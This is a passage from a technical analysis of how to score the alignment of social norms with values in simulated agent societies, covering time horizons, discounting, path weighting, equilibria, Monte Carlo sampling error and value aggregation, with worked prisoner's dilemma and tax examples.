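| Incremental tax | +0.059 | +0.045 |

In the untaxed game, β has usually overtaken α by the twentieth round. The taxes slow the rate at which β catches up. If β defects ten times, α ends with 105 and β with 150 without a tax, while under the incremental tax α ends with 75 and β with 70.

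The tax society is sensitive to the horizon too. Suppose the government taxed everyone's wealth at 100% at each step, paid it back in equal shares, and caught evaders at the 44% rate in Montes and Sierra's best norms for equality. After one step, every honest agent would have the same amount, and the equality score would be about 0.95, against about 0.56 for the published norms. But evaders who escape detection keep all their wealth and still receive a share, so they move further ahead of everyone else until the government catches them. After ten steps, the score under the 100% tax would fall to about 0.89, while the published norms reach 0.95. A search with a horizon of one step would therefore rank the 100% tax above the norms that Montes and Sierra found.

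### Weighting the steps differently

The group's papers suggest three ways of treating time differently but do not develop any of them. Montes and Sierra (2020) note that other fields commonly use a discount parameter, which reduces the weight of transitions in the distant future. Sierra and colleagues suggest the opposite, giving the distant future more weight. Both papers also consider accounting for fluctuations along the path.

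Discounting multiplies the gain at step d by γ^(d−1), where γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, the first gain counts in full, the second counts for 0.9 and the third for 0.81. The discounted sum of gains is

Σ_d γ^(d−1) × (g(s_d) − g(s_{d−1}))

Each state between the first and the last appears in two terms of this sum. The score g(s_d) enters with weight γ^(d−1) as the end of step d and with weight −γ^d as the start of step d + 1. The two no longer cancel, and what remains is (1 − γ) × γ^(d−1). The last state appears only once, with weight γ^(l−1). The sum is therefore equal to

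(1 − γ) × Σ_{d<l} γ^(d−1) × g(s_d) + γ^(l−1) × g(s_l) − g(s₀)

A discounted sum of gains equals a weighted average of the levels at all the states after the start, minus the starting level. When the discount factor γ is 1, all the weight falls on the final state. Lowering γ moves weight to earlier states, and on a very long path the final state then has almost no weight.

Not dividing this sum by the path's length also stops the accident's effect from fading as the path gets longer. With γ = 0.9, the car's accident scores −0.2 − 0.9 × 0.4 = −0.56 at every horizon of two steps or more. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* likewise defines the alignment of a path as a sum, without dividing by its length. Without discounting, a sum of gains would keep the accident at −0.6, but a sum of levels would grow with the length of the path, so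 it would fairly compare only paths of equal length.

Discounting still requires a judgement about time. In the fishing example over five years, open fishing has the higher discounted score if γ is below about 0.82, and the quota does if γ is above that. On an endless path, the average position of the weights is step 1/(1 − γ), so setting γ = 0.9 is roughly like counting only the first ten steps, except that the weights decline gradually.

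The derivation also explains why giving later gains more weight rewards delay. For any weights w₁, w₂ and so on, the score of an intermediate state s_d enters with weight w_d − w_{d+1}, which is negative if the weights increase. With weights of 1, 2 and 3, the sum over three steps is

3g(s₃) − g(s₂) − g(s₁) − g(s₀)

If later changes had larger weights, better conditions in the first two steps would lower the norm's score, even if the final state stayed the same. Giving larger weights to later levels instead, as in (g(s₁) + 2g(s₂) + 3g(s₃))/6, does not have this effect.

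Fluctuation is harder to handle. A designer could subtract the variance of the scores from their average, but a sudden improvement and an equally large collapse have the same variance, and a norm that makes things worse by the same amount at every step has zero variance.

The effect of the variance penalty also depends on the length of the path. Suppose a norm raises a state score from 0.2 to 0.8, and the gains alternate between 0.1 above and 0.1 below their average. The variance of the gains is 0.01 however many steps the rise takes. If it takes ten steps, the average gain is 0.06 and the penalised score is 0.05. If it takes a hundred steps, the average gain is 0.006 and the penalised score is −0.004, so the norm appears to be misaligned even though it achieves the same improvement. Subtracting fluctuations in the state score from its average level would avoid this problem, because that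 average does not shrink towards zero as the path gets longer.

### Choosing a horizon

Some interactions have a natural end, such as the last round of a game with a known number of rounds, or the year by which a city must meet a pollution target. In her thesis, Montes uses a program to build a tree of possible moves from the rules of an interaction, then averages the scores of the states where the interaction ends. The description of the interaction then determines the length of the paths, though the modeller still decides where that description stops.

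If a norm stays in force indefinitely, it is reasonable to end the paths at its next review. A platform that revises its rules every year can simulate one year, then start the next simulation from the state its users have actually reached. But this favours norms whose harms come after the review, so the designer should also check what happens later. For example, open fishing would pass a review after three years even though the fish stock would already be in decline.

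Another option is to run the simulation until the result settles. This works for the final state and the average level if they approach a limit. In the prisoner's dilemma without a tax, the expected gap from a start of zero is 0.590 after ten rounds and 0.599 after a hundred. Its limit is 0.6, so ten rounds are nearly enough. Running the simulation longer doesn't help with the average gain, which approaches zero under every norm when the state score is bounded.

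The designer can report scores for every horizon shorter than the chosen one with very little extra computation, because a path of a hundred steps includes the first ten, twenty and fifty. Montes and Sierra made videos of the intermediate states on one sample path for each of their best norm systems, but they report scores only for the end of the path. A graph of the average state score at each step would show whether and when the norms' ranking changes.

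If one norm leads at every step, the choice of horizon does not affect the ranking. For example, when α always cooperates, β plays at random and both start with nothing, the incremental tax ranks above no tax at every horizon from two rounds onwards. This is because the gap is 4k/(3l + k) with the tax and 3k/(2l + k) without it, and the first is smaller whenever β defects at least once but not every time.

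## Which paths count and how the agents behave

Once the horizon is fixed, the modeller must decide how much each path counts. The 2019 definition gives every path that the norm permits the same weight, however often agents take it. Sierra and colleagues call this an initial proposal and admit that it is unrealistic, since norms can make some states more likely than others and agents rarely choose between their options with equal probability. They suggest giving improbable paths less weight when the probabilities are known, and leave the effects of the equal-weight assumption to future work.

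### Why counting paths is fragile

Suppose an agent under some norm can take a good action or a bad one. The good action has one continuation, with an average score of +0.5 per step. The bad action has nine continuations of the same length, each with an average of −0.5. Weighting all ten paths equally gives an alignment of (0.5 − 9 × 0.5)/10 = −0.4. If the agent chooses each action half the time, the alignment is 0.

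Because more paths follow the bad action, weighting all paths equally amounts to assuming that the agent takes that action 90% of the time, even though nothing about the agent supports this.

The names of the actions also matter, because each transition is labelled with its action, so two names for the same action make two transitions. Suppose the good action is accepting an offer. If the modeller lists nine ways to accept it, such as by phone or by email, the model has nine transitions with the same result instead of one.

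| | Good action listed once | Good action listed nine times |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weight on every path | −0.4 | 0 |
| Equal chance for every listed action | 0 | +0.4 |

The world is the same in all four cases. Choosing at random between the listed actions removes the influence of the continuations but not of the list. Both influences disappear if the modeller knows how often agents accept. If they accept 70% of the time, the alignment is 0.7 × 0.5 − 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.2, however many ways of accepting are listed.

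Sierra and colleagues describe their assumption both as equal weight for all paths and as equal probability for all transitions. Physicists who study random walks have worked out when these two descriptions are equivalent. In *Localization of maximal entropy random walk*, Burda and Duda (2008) consider a particle that jumps at each step to a randomly chosen neighbouring point. All paths of a given length between two points are equally probable on a regular lattice, but not on an irregular one. *From Maximal Entropy Random Walk to quantum thermodynamics* (2011) states that the ordinary walk makes paths through points with fewer connections more probable, and that only one random walk makes all paths of the same length between the same two points equally probable.

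The repeated prisoner's dilemma is regular in this sense, because the players have the same moves in every round. Counting paths and choosing moves at random therefore give the same alignment, so the 2019 results do not depend on which method is used. But a norm that forbids an action in some states but not others makes the world irregular.

The two assumptions can then describe very different societies. Suppose that users of a platform can buy, sell or leave at each step, and that those who leave never return. Over ten steps there are 2,047 possible paths, and the user never leaves on 1,024 of them. If all paths have equal weight, about half of the users remain at the end. If users choose between the three options with equal probability at each step, only (2/3)¹⁰, or 1.7%, remain. Weighting paths equally also makes the chance of leaving at the first step depend on how long the simulation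 runs. It is 1/3 if the simulation stops after one step and 1/2,047 if it stops after ten.

A modeller who knows nothing about the agents could give every path equal weight or make every available move equally likely at each step. Ochab (2012), in *Maximal-entropy random walk unifies centrality measures*, shows that equal path weights maximise uncertainty about the whole path, while equally likely moves maximise uncertainty about the next move. Either could be called the most random, but probabilities for each step better describe agents who decide one step at a time.

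### From a count to an expectation

With probabilities, the formula for paths of length l becomes

Algn = Σ_p P(p) × (1/l) × Σ_d Prf(p_I[d], p_F[d])

Here P(p) is the probability of path p. If each joint action has only one possible result, P(p) is the product of the probabilities that the agents choose the actions along the path. Equal weighting is the special case in which P(p) is the same for every path.

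In 2022, Montes and Sierra replaced the count with an expected value over simulated runs of the society, so paths that occur often in the simulation count for more. The result still depends on the program that generates the paths, and they state that the norms and the agents' decision-making models together determine a transition.

Their notation labels the alignment with the norm system and the value but not with the decision-making models, even though changing those models can change the result. A more complete label would be Algn(N, v, π), where π is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state.

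### The same taxes with different players

The 2019 prisoner's dilemma contains examples of this. In the published table, when α chooses at random, all three norms tie under Equations 8 and 9 if β always cooperates, but the incremental tax ranks first if β always defects. The two cases differ only in β's permitted action. However, these rows are weak evidence because the printed formulas do not reproduce them for players who start with nothing.

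Equation 10, which scores α's own relative gain, gives a firmer example. If both players start with 10 and α chooses at random, the alignments over ten rounds are as follows.

| | No tax | One-third tax | Incremental tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| β always cooperates | 0.185 | 0.160 | 0.138 |
| β always defects | 0.082 | 0.063 | 0.082 |

A government choosing between the two taxes would choose the one-third tax in the first case and the incremental tax in the second. The one-third tax leaves α more per round when β cooperates, but the incremental tax leaves α more when both players defect.

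### Alignment equilibrium

Behaviour affects the score, and in 2020 Montes and Sierra asked how agents would behave if they cared about the score themselves. They kept the norms fixed and varied the players' strategies, which are rules for choosing the next action based on the game so far. Their notation for alignment has the strategies where the 2019 notation has the norm.

They define an alignment equilibrium as a set of strategies, one for each agent, such that no agent can raise its own alignment by changing only its own strategy:

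Algn_i(e*_i, e*_−i) ≥ Algn_i(e_i, e*_−i) for every agent i and every strategy e_i

Here e*_i is agent i's strategy in the equilibrium, and e*_−i is the strategies of all the other agents. The agents may hold different values, so one can maximise equality while another maximises personal gain. A set of strategies has Pareto optimal alignment if no other set gives some agent a higher alignment without giving another a lower one. Montes and Sierra did not establish the conditions under which an alignment equilibrium exists.

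The search for equilibria in the untaxed prisoner's dilemma used 10,000 sampled paths of ten rounds, starting at (0, 0). The values were equality, scored by the Gini index after each round, and personal gain, scored by the winnings in each round. In the simpler half of the study, each player cooperated with a fixed probability, independently of the other.

For personal gain, the results can be derived exactly. Let a be the probability that α cooperates, and b the probability that β does. From the payoffs of 6, 0, 9 and 3, α's expected winnings per round are

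6ab + 9(1 − a)b + 3(1 − a)(1 − b) = 3 − 3a + 6b

Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 3 and raises the other player's by 6, whatever the other does. On Montes and Sierra's scale, α's alignment is −1/3 − (2/3)a + (4/3)b. This is highest at a = 0 whatever the value of b, and β's alignment is likewise highest at b = 0, so the only equilibrium is mutual defection, where each player's alignment is −1/3. This equilibrium is not Pareto optimal, because mutual cooperation would give both players +1/3.

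For equality, Montes and Sierra report that any pair of equal cooperation rates is an equilibrium. If β cooperates 30% of the time, α does best to cooperate 30% of the time too. The only Pareto optimal outcomes are both players always cooperating and both always defecting, because these keep their winnings equal after every round. Equality therefore gives each player a reason to match the other, but not to cooperate more.

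The claim about equal rates is true in the long run but not over ten rounds. If β cooperates 10% of the time, α's alignment is about 0.67 if it does the same and about 0.74 if it never cooperates. Equal rates give both players the same expected winnings, but on any given path one of them gets ahead by luck. The probability that their moves differ in a given round is 0.18 if both cooperate 10% of the time, but only 0.10 if α never cooperates. Over a very long game the luck evens out, and equal rates become the best choice.

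If α cares about personal gain and β about equality, mutual defection is again the only equilibrium. Defecting is always best for α, and β then keeps the winnings equal by defecting too. Switching to mutual cooperation would raise α's alignment and leave β's at its maximum of 1, so this equilibrium is not Pareto optimal either.

### Strategies that react

In the other half of the study, β still cooperates with a fixed probability, but α responds to the previous round. In the opening round α picks either move with equal probability, and then follows one of three strategies:

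- **Tit-for-tat:** α repeats β's previous move.
- **Mostly cooperate:** α defects if both players defected in the previous round, and otherwise cooperates.
- **Mostly defect:** α cooperates if both players cooperated in the previous round, and otherwise defects.

Montes and Sierra found that under tit-for-tat, equality hardly depends on how often β cooperates. α copies each of β's moves one round later, so their numbers of cooperative moves never differ by more than one. After any round, the gap between their winnings is either 0 or 9, with equal probability. More cooperation still helps equality a little, because a gap of 9 matters less when both players are richer. The alignment rises from 0.65 if β never cooperates to 0.74 if β always does.

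When the value is personal gain, α's best strategy is always mostly defect, followed by tit-for-tat and then mostly cooperate. β's best strategy depends on α's. Against tit-for-tat, β's alignment rises from −0.27 if it never cooperates to +0.27 if it always does. Against mostly defect, β does best never to cooperate. Against mostly cooperate, β does best to cooperate about 30% of the time, because a single cooperative move after a mutual defection brings α back to cooperating. This gives β an alignment of 0.58, compared with 0.27 for constant cooperation.

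The table compares the equilibria that Montes and Sierra report with those that follow from their definition and an exact calculation. "Always" and "never" refer to how often β cooperates.

| α's value | β's value | Reported equilibria | Recalculated equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equality | Equality | Tit-for-tat or mostly cooperate; always | The same, and mostly defect; never |
| Gain | Gain | Tit-for-tat or mostly defect; never | Mostly defect; never |
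| Gain | Equality | Tit-for-tat or mostly defect; never | Mostly defect; never |
| Equality | Gain | Tit-for-tat or mostly cooperate; always | Tit-for-tat; always, and mostly defect; never |

Some of the reported pairs fail because strategies that produce the same moves can respond differently when the other agent changes its behaviour. If β never cooperates, α defects from the second round on under both tit-for-tat and mostly defect. But against tit-for-tat, β would gain by starting to cooperate, so it would not stay at zero cooperation. Montes and Sierra point out this improvement themselves when they explain why the equilibrium is not Pareto optimal.

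Their table also omits an equilibrium with poor alignment for equality. If α follows the mostly-defect strategy and β never cooperates, the alignment is 0.65, and neither player can raise it alone. It falls to about 0.59 if β cooperates 10% of the time. Both players would prefer the 0.74 they could reach with tit-for-tat and constant cooperation, but both would have to change strategy.

Montes and Sierra conclude that reactive strategies shift the equilibrium for equality towards cooperation, and that the value of the player who reacts determines the outcome. The recalculation supports the weaker conclusion that cooperation can be an equilibrium only if α cares about equality, and that mutual defection remains an equilibrium even then.

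When α cares about gain, even tit-for-tat does not last, because if β always cooperates, α scores 0.37 with tit-for-tat and 0.67 with mostly defect. *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) notes that self-interested players can have equilibria other than constant defection only if the game repeats endlessly. Simulated agents that plan ahead should therefore not treat the end of the simulation as the end of the game. If they do, a ten-round horizon chosen for convenience could remove their reason to cooperate.

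### Agents who break or adapt to a norm

The 2020 study has no taxes, so it does not rank any norms. Montes and Sierra left the question of whether taxes, fines or bans shift the equilibria to future work. Their tax society does have norms, but its ten evaders and 190 taxpayers never change their behaviour. In 2022, they called this mix an arbitrary choice for the example and said they expected the best norms to depend on how the agents reason and on the proportion of each type.

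This matters because evaders pay on average only 71% of the tax due under the best norms for equality. Honest agents who noticed this and cared only about their average payment would start evading too.

If all 200 did so, exactly a fifth of the evaders would be in the poorest group, because a fifth of all agents are. The fairness score would then be −0.6 under any norm system, so the norms that scored 0.93 would do no better than no norms at all. The equality score would also fall, because chance would decide who paid at each step. With a flat tax of 27% and equal payouts, which is close to the best norms for equality, it would be roughly 0.6 after ten steps instead of about 0.95.

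Complete evasion is an extreme case, and many real people pay their taxes for reasons other than the risk of a fine. But these norms scored highly in a society where nobody could respond to them, so a search that maximises the score does not penalise norms that encourage evasion.

Riad and colleagues relaxed part of the assumption by choosing the number of evaders at random in each iteration. Norms that do well in this test depend less on there being exactly ten evaders, but the evaders still do not respond to the fine or to the chance of detection.

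On an open platform, the population also changes while the norm is in force. Montes and Sierra acknowledged in 2021 that norms designed in advance, as theirs are, cannot successfully regulate a system whose participants come and go. Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues (2026) address this problem in *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium*. They use "equilibrium" for a state in which a system's norms fit its members' values, which is different from an alignment equilibrium. This fit can deteriorate as members join, leave or change their values, so they propose monitoring it continually and revising the norms when it does.

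Ajmeri and colleagues also want metrics that distinguish people who follow a norm because they accept it from those who follow it because they fear a penalty. An alignment score cannot tell the two groups apart if they produce the same paths. Yet they may behave very differently once enforcement weakens, so the same score can be much more fragile in one society than in another.

### Making a score robust to behaviour

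A designer can deal with uncertain behaviour by calculating the alignment for a set B of plausible behaviours instead of one. The simplest report is the range from the lowest score to the highest. A cautious designer could rank norms by the worst case:

min over π in B of Algn(N, v, π)

The result depends on how wide B is. In a ten-round prisoner's dilemma where both players start at zero and Equation 7 scores equality, allowing every possible sequence of moves gives all three norms the same range, from −0.1 to 0, so neither the range nor the worst case distinguishes them. The score is −0.1 if one player exploits the other in every round, and 0 if the two always make the same move.

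Comparing the norms one behaviour at a time is more informative. Suppose that both players start with the same wealth w. They play m rounds of mutual cooperation and d rounds of mutual defection. The player who ends up richer is the only one to defect in r rounds, and the poorer player is the only one to defect in q rounds. The final relative gaps are

No tax: (r − q) / (r + (w + 6m + 3d)/9)

Incremental tax: (r − q) / (r + (w + 3m + 3d)/4)

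The second denominator is never smaller than the first, so the incremental tax never leaves more inequality than no tax, whatever the players do. This result requires no probabilities and is much stronger than a lead of 0.0026 for one kind of play.

The incremental tax never gives lower alignment than no tax if the players make the same moves under both norms. But the tax could change their moves. Mutual cooperation pays no better than mutual defection under it, so players who had been cooperating because it paid would lose that reason. If they always cooperated without the tax and chose at random with it, the alignment would be 0 without the tax and about −0.023 with it.

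To allow for this, a designer has to predict behaviour separately under each norm, for example by finding the equilibria. If both players care only about their winnings in each round, defecting is best for them under all three norms. Both then always earn the same amount, so every norm scores 0 for equality and the incremental tax loses its advantage. The norms then differ only in wealth, since each player keeps 3 per round with no tax or the incremental tax, and 2 under the one-third tax.

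Using equilibria still requires judgement. The designer has to know what the agents value, which may not be the value the norm is meant to promote. A norm may also have several equilibria with different scores, as with the two outcomes for equality in the 2020 game. The designer should then report both the worst and the best scores. Real agents may not reach any equilibrium, especially soon after a rule changes. A platform operator can start from recorded user behaviour, test moderate departures from it and the responses that would benefit users most, and prefer a norm that scores higher than the alternatives in every case.

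## How many paths to sample

Once the modeller fixes the starting state, the horizon and the agents' behaviour, a norm's alignment has a single value, which can be calculated exactly in a small world. The ten-round prisoner's dilemma where α always cooperates has 1,024 possible paths. Sierra and colleagues sampled 20,000, which took about twenty times as much work as going through every possible path once and gave a less accurate answer. Going through every path isn't feasible in the tax society, because each of its 200 agents can start with any amount between 0 and 100. Montes and Sierra recommend a "sufficiently large random sample" of paths, but they don't say how large, and they publish their scores without margins of error.

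### The procedure

Haugh (2017), in *Simulation Efficiency and an Introduction to Variance Reduction Methods*, starts from the standard way of estimating an expected value by simulation. For alignment, it has five steps:

1. Fix the starting state (or a rule for drawing one at random), the agents' behaviour, the horizon l and the number of paths n.
2. Simulate n paths of l transitions under the norm, with new random draws for each path.
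3. Give each path one score under the chosen reading (gain, level or final state).
4. Average the n path scores to get the estimated alignment.
5. Calculate the standard error, s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the path scores. Report the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors.

If the modeller repeated the whole procedure many times, about 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the true alignment.

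This margin covers only sampling error, and sampling more paths cannot correct a wrong assumption about behaviour. With 20,000 paths, the untaxed game has an alignment with equality (Equation 7) of −0.0590 ± 0.0002 when α always cooperates. If α always defects instead, the alignment is −0.0730, a change about 65 times as large as the margin.

The sample size n is the number of paths, not the number of transitions. Different paths are independent, but the steps on one path are not, because each starts where the last one ended. Suppose that each path has ten steps, and that a platform becomes either safe or unsafe at the first step, with equal probability, and then never changes. If safe states score 1 and unsafe states score 0, all the steps on a path have the same score, so the last nine add no information. With 500 paths, the standard error of the mean score is 0.022. Treating the 5,000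 steps as independent would give 0.007, about a third of the correct value.

Treating transitions as independent can also make the standard error too large. Under Equation 7, a round that widens the gap between the players is often followed by rounds that narrow it, so the scores on one path partly cancel. For the untaxed game, assuming independence among the 200,000 transitions in the 2019 sample would give a standard error of 0.0006, more than five times the correct figure of 0.0001.

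### A bound for any norm

Before running a simulation, the modeller does not know how much the path scores will vary, but does know that they lie between −1 and 1. That is enough for a guarantee. Hoeffding's inequality, published in 1963, limits the probability that a sum of independent, bounded random variables strays far from its expected value. With the two-sided form in MathWorld's *Hoeffding Inequality*, the probability that the estimate is wrong by ε or more is at most

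2 × exp(−nε² / 2)

Setting this to 0.05 and solving for ε gives the largest error at 95% confidence:

ε = √(2 × ln 40 / n) ≈ 2.72 / √n

Halving the error therefore takes four times as many paths. Sierra and colleagues used 20,000 paths per score in 2019, and Montes and Sierra used 10,000 in 2020 and 500 in 2021 and 2022. The table gives the bound for each sample size, then two sharper figures for the untaxed game in which α always cooperates and β chooses at random.

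| Paths | Bound for scores from −1 to 1 | Bound for scores from −0.1 to 0 | Margin from the actual spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.12 | 0.006 | 0.0014 |
| 10,000 | 0.027 | 0.0014 | 0.0003 |
| 20,000 | 0.019 | 0.0010 | 0.0002 |

Actual errors are usually much smaller than the general bound, for two reasons. First, path scores may not span the whole range from −1 to 1. Under Equation 7, ten rounds that start from equality can only average between −0.1 and 0, which makes the bound twenty times tighter. Second, the bound allows for the worst case, in which half the paths score at the top of the range and half at the bottom. In the untaxed game, most paths end with similar levels of inequality, and the standard deviation of the path scores is only about 0.015.

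The margin in the last column relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent scores approximately follows a bell curve. TU Berlin's *Hoeffding's Inequality* notes that the theorem describes what happens as the sample grows and gives no guarantee for a sample of a given size. Hoeffding's bound holds for every sample size and every distribution of scores within the range.

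In the tax society, the true fairness score is known to be −0.60 when nobody's wealth changes, and Montes and Sierra report −0.59. The number of evaders in the poorest group varies between paths with a standard deviation of about 1.2, which gives a standard error of 0.011 for 500 paths. An error of 0.01 is therefore ordinary, though the general bound allows errors up to 0.12.

Sampling error may also explain two small discrepancies between their papers. For the same norms, the Shapley value of detection for equality is 0.08 in the 2021 paper and 0.07 in the 2022 paper, while that of the fine for fairness rises from 0.41 to 0.42. Neither paper explains the differences, and a tiny change in an estimate can alter its rounded value. The second decimal place of these results is therefore not very reliable.

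### Comparing two norms

A designer usually wants to know which of two norms scores higher, and this can require much more precision than estimating a single score. In the prisoner's dilemma where α always cooperates, the incremental tax scores only 0.0026 higher than no tax. Applying the general bound to each norm separately would take more than four million paths per norm to guarantee the right order.

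The actual spread of the path scores makes the task easier. *Comparing System Configurations* shows that when two samples are independent, the variance of the difference between their means is the sum of the two variances, each divided by its own sample size. The path scores have a standard deviation of about 0.015 under no tax and 0.016 under the incremental tax, so the difference between two independent paths has a standard deviation of about 0.022. The next table shows how often an estimate would put the norms in the wrong order.

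| Paths per norm | Standard error of the difference | Chance of the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0022 | 12% |
| 500 | 0.0010 | 0.4% |
| 20,000 | 0.00016 | practically zero |

The 2019 sample was therefore easily large enough for this comparison, but a sample of 100 would have given the wrong result about one time in eight.

Reusing the same random moves for both norms makes the comparison far more precise. The program draws β's ten moves once, calculates the final inequality under each norm, and records the difference. If β happens to defect seven times, inequality is high under both norms, and subtracting cancels this shared effect. The standard deviation of the difference falls from 0.022 to 0.0004, so a hundred shared paths give as precise a comparison as about 250,000 independent paths per norm. In this game the order of the two norms cannot reverse, because the incremental tax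 never leaves more inequality than no tax when the moves are the same.

Shared moves also make ties obvious. No tax and the one-third tax have the same alignment under Equation 7 for players who start with nothing, but two independent samples would almost never give exactly the same average. The modeller would need a tolerance, and about 0.0003, or two standard errors, would be reasonable for 20,000 paths. With shared moves, the difference is zero on every path.

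Simulation researchers call this method common random numbers. Glasserman and Yao (1992), in *Some Guidelines and Guarantees for Common Random Numbers*, explain it with the formula for the variance of a difference:

Var(X − Y) = Var(X) + Var(Y) − 2 × Cov(X, Y)

The two systems determine the first two terms, but the person running the simulation controls the covariance. Independent samples make it zero. Shared random numbers usually make it positive, which reduces the variance of the difference.

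Common random numbers can also make the correlation between results under the two norms negative. Suppose a program draws a number between 0 and 1 for each of β's moves, and β defects on low numbers under one norm but on high numbers under the other. When a path under the first norm has many defections, the matching path under the second has few, and the standard deviation of the difference rises from 0.022 to 0.031. *On the Effectiveness of Common Random Numbers* reports experiments in which the method also increased the variance in a typical inventory model. Glasserman and Yao note that the method works well with a broad range of models but has been proved advantageous only for a rather limited class. The standard deviation of the path-by-path differences shows whether it has helped in a particular case.

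If the agents respond to the norm, their moves may differ between the two simulations, so the program should reuse the random numbers behind the moves instead of the moves themselves. In the tax society, it could draw the agents' starting wealth once for both norms, along with one number for each evader at each step. The government catches the evader if the number is below the detection rate, so every evader caught at a rate of 44% is also caught at 45%. Luck then has little effect on the comparison between the two rates. Each number should have a fixed purpose. Otherwise one extra draw under either norm shifts all the later ones, and the two simulations no longer match.

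Haugh also covers a related method, antithetic variates, which can make the estimate of a single norm's score more precise. In the untaxed game, the program can pair each path with one in which all of β's moves are reversed, so a path with seven defections is paired with one that has three. The average score of a pair has a standard deviation of 0.0013, compared with 0.011 for two independent paths. Because the two paths in a pair depend on each other, the sample size for the standard error is the number of pairs.

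### The luck of the winner

A search for the best norm compares many estimates, and sampling error is likely to have raised the highest one. Suppose that 100 norm systems all have a true fairness score of 0.89, and that each evader ends up in the poorest group independently of the others. With 500 paths, the standard error is about 0.006. The highest of the 100 estimates will on average be 2.5 standard errors too high, at about 0.906. A search that stops when an estimate reaches 0.9 would probably stop here, even though no candidate has a true score that high.

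Montes and Sierra's search, which had this stopping rule, kept 100 candidates and ran for up to 500 rounds. That allows up to 50,000 estimates, so the best score could be high partly by chance. However, the noise is small compared with their results. For a fairness score of 0.93, the standard error is about 0.005 on the same assumption, and the highest of 50,000 estimates for equally good candidates would typically be only about 0.02 too high. The norms they found are probably good, but the published scores may be slightly inflated.

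Their search also carries the five best candidates over to the next round, which they say guarantees that the best alignment never falls. When the estimates are noisy, the guarantee requires the program to keep each candidate's old score, so a candidate that scored too high by chance keeps that score. Scoring the survivors again in every round and averaging the results would give up the guarantee but gradually correct these inflated scores.

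However the search is run, the designer should score the winning norm again on fresh paths and report only the new score. This is necessary even if the search uses the same random numbers for every candidate. Sharing them makes the comparisons more precise, but after thousands of comparisons the winner may be one that happens to suit those 500 paths.

A small sample is still sensible during the search. Scoring 50,000 candidates requires 25 million simulated paths at 500 paths each, and a billion at 20,000 each. It takes less computation to search with small samples, then compare the best ten or twenty candidates on a large new sample, using common random numbers. Since the best candidate is also chosen from this final comparison, its reported score should come from another new sample.

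### Disasters that never appear in the sample

Suppose a norm leads to disaster on one path in 1,000. The probability that a designer who samples 500 paths sees no disaster is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 61%.

An event this rare can change the average by at most 0.002. But missing it undermines any check on individual paths, such as a floor, because the designer would wrongly conclude that the norm always respects the floor.

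The standard error doesn't reveal the problem either. If all 500 sampled paths score 0.9, their standard deviation is zero, so the reported margin of error is also zero. The general bound of 0.12 is still correct, but it is too wide to be much help.

If none of n sampled paths contains a disaster, a designer can report with 95% confidence that the frequency of disasters is below about 3/n. For 500 paths, this limit is 0.6%, or one path in 167. Ruling out a frequency of one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 paths without a disaster, and ruling out one in a million takes about three million.

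For very rare disasters, it is more efficient to simulate the disaster more often than it really happens and correct for this afterwards. This method is called importance sampling, and *Efficiency-Improvement Techniques* (Haas, 2020) lists estimating rare events as one of its uses. Suppose the disaster happens only after a brake failure, which occurs on one path in 1,000. The program can raise the probability of failure to one in ten, so 500 sampled paths contain about fifty failures. It then multiplies each path's score by a weight, which is the path's real probability divided by its simulated one. The weight is 0.001/0.1 = 0.01 for a path with a failure and 0.999/0.9 ≈ 1.11 for one without.

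Haas warns that such methods are worthwhile only if they save more computation than they add, and they also make the program more complex. For norms, the designer also has to know beforehand which event leads to the disaster and how likely it is. If the disaster comes from a loophole nobody has thought of, the designer doesn't know which probability to raise, and can only simulate more paths and look at the worst of them.

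## Combining several values and several people

A norm usually affects several values at once, and people rarely agree about how much it helps or harms each of them. To give the norm a single score, a designer needs one rule for combining values and another for combining people. Sierra and colleagues call these rules aggregation functions and describe two routes to a single score:

- **Values first:** combine each person's scores for the different values, then combine the people.
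- **People first:** combine everyone's scores for each value, then combine the values.

If every step is a simple average, both routes give the same result, because each adds up all the scores and divides by the number of people times the number of values. Other rules can give different results. Suppose a platform starts checking its users' identities, and two users, α and β, score the change for security and privacy.

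| | Security | Privacy | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| α | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| β | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Average | 0 | 0 | |

Averaging across people first gives 0 for each value, so the minimum across values is 0. Taking each person's minimum first gives −1 for both people, so the average is −1. Both people think the change does the worst possible harm to something they value, but their scores cancel out when averaged first because they disagree about which value it harms.

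Averaging each value's scores across people and then taking the minimum across values never gives a lower result than taking each person's minimum first and then averaging. Each person's minimum is at most their score for any given value, so the average of the minimums is at most the average score for that value. A designer who uses the minimum to protect individuals from serious harm should therefore apply it to each person's scores before averaging.

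### Which averages agree

Sierra and colleagues add in a footnote that other kinds of average would also make the two routes agree, which is true of some averages. The geometric mean works for positive scores, since both routes multiply all the scores and take the same root. *Self-commuting lattice polynomial functions* (2009) calls the general property strong bisymmetry: combining a table's rows first gives the same result as combining its columns first. Using the minimum for both people and values also has this property, because both routes find the lowest score in the table.

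The median does not. The next table shows an example from *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (2014), converted to scores of 1 and −1.

| | Value 1 | Value 2 | Value 3 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Person 2 | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Person 3 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Median | 1 | −1 | 1 | |

The median of the last column is −1, but the median of the last row is 1. Most people are against the norm overall, but most think it promotes value 1, and most think it promotes value 3. When all the scores are 1 or −1, the median of three scores is a majority vote, and this disagreement between the medians is known as the Ostrogorski paradox.

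Deciding value by value can also go wrong when a designer chooses several norms, each by majority vote on the value it concerns. *Condorcet Winners and Anscombes Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting* (2025) describes Anscombe's paradox, in which a majority of voters would have been happier if every decision had gone the other way.

Even with arithmetic averages, the two orders can give different results if people weight the values differently. In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (2025), each agent has its own positive weights, which add up to 1. Suppose α gives security a weight of 0.9 and privacy 0.1, while β does the reverse. With the scores for the identity checks, α's weighted average is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8, and β's is also 0.8, so the values-first result is 0.8. The people-first result is 0 whatever weights the designer uses, because each value's average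 across the two users is 0. Only the values-first result reflects that each user thinks the change helps the value they care about most.

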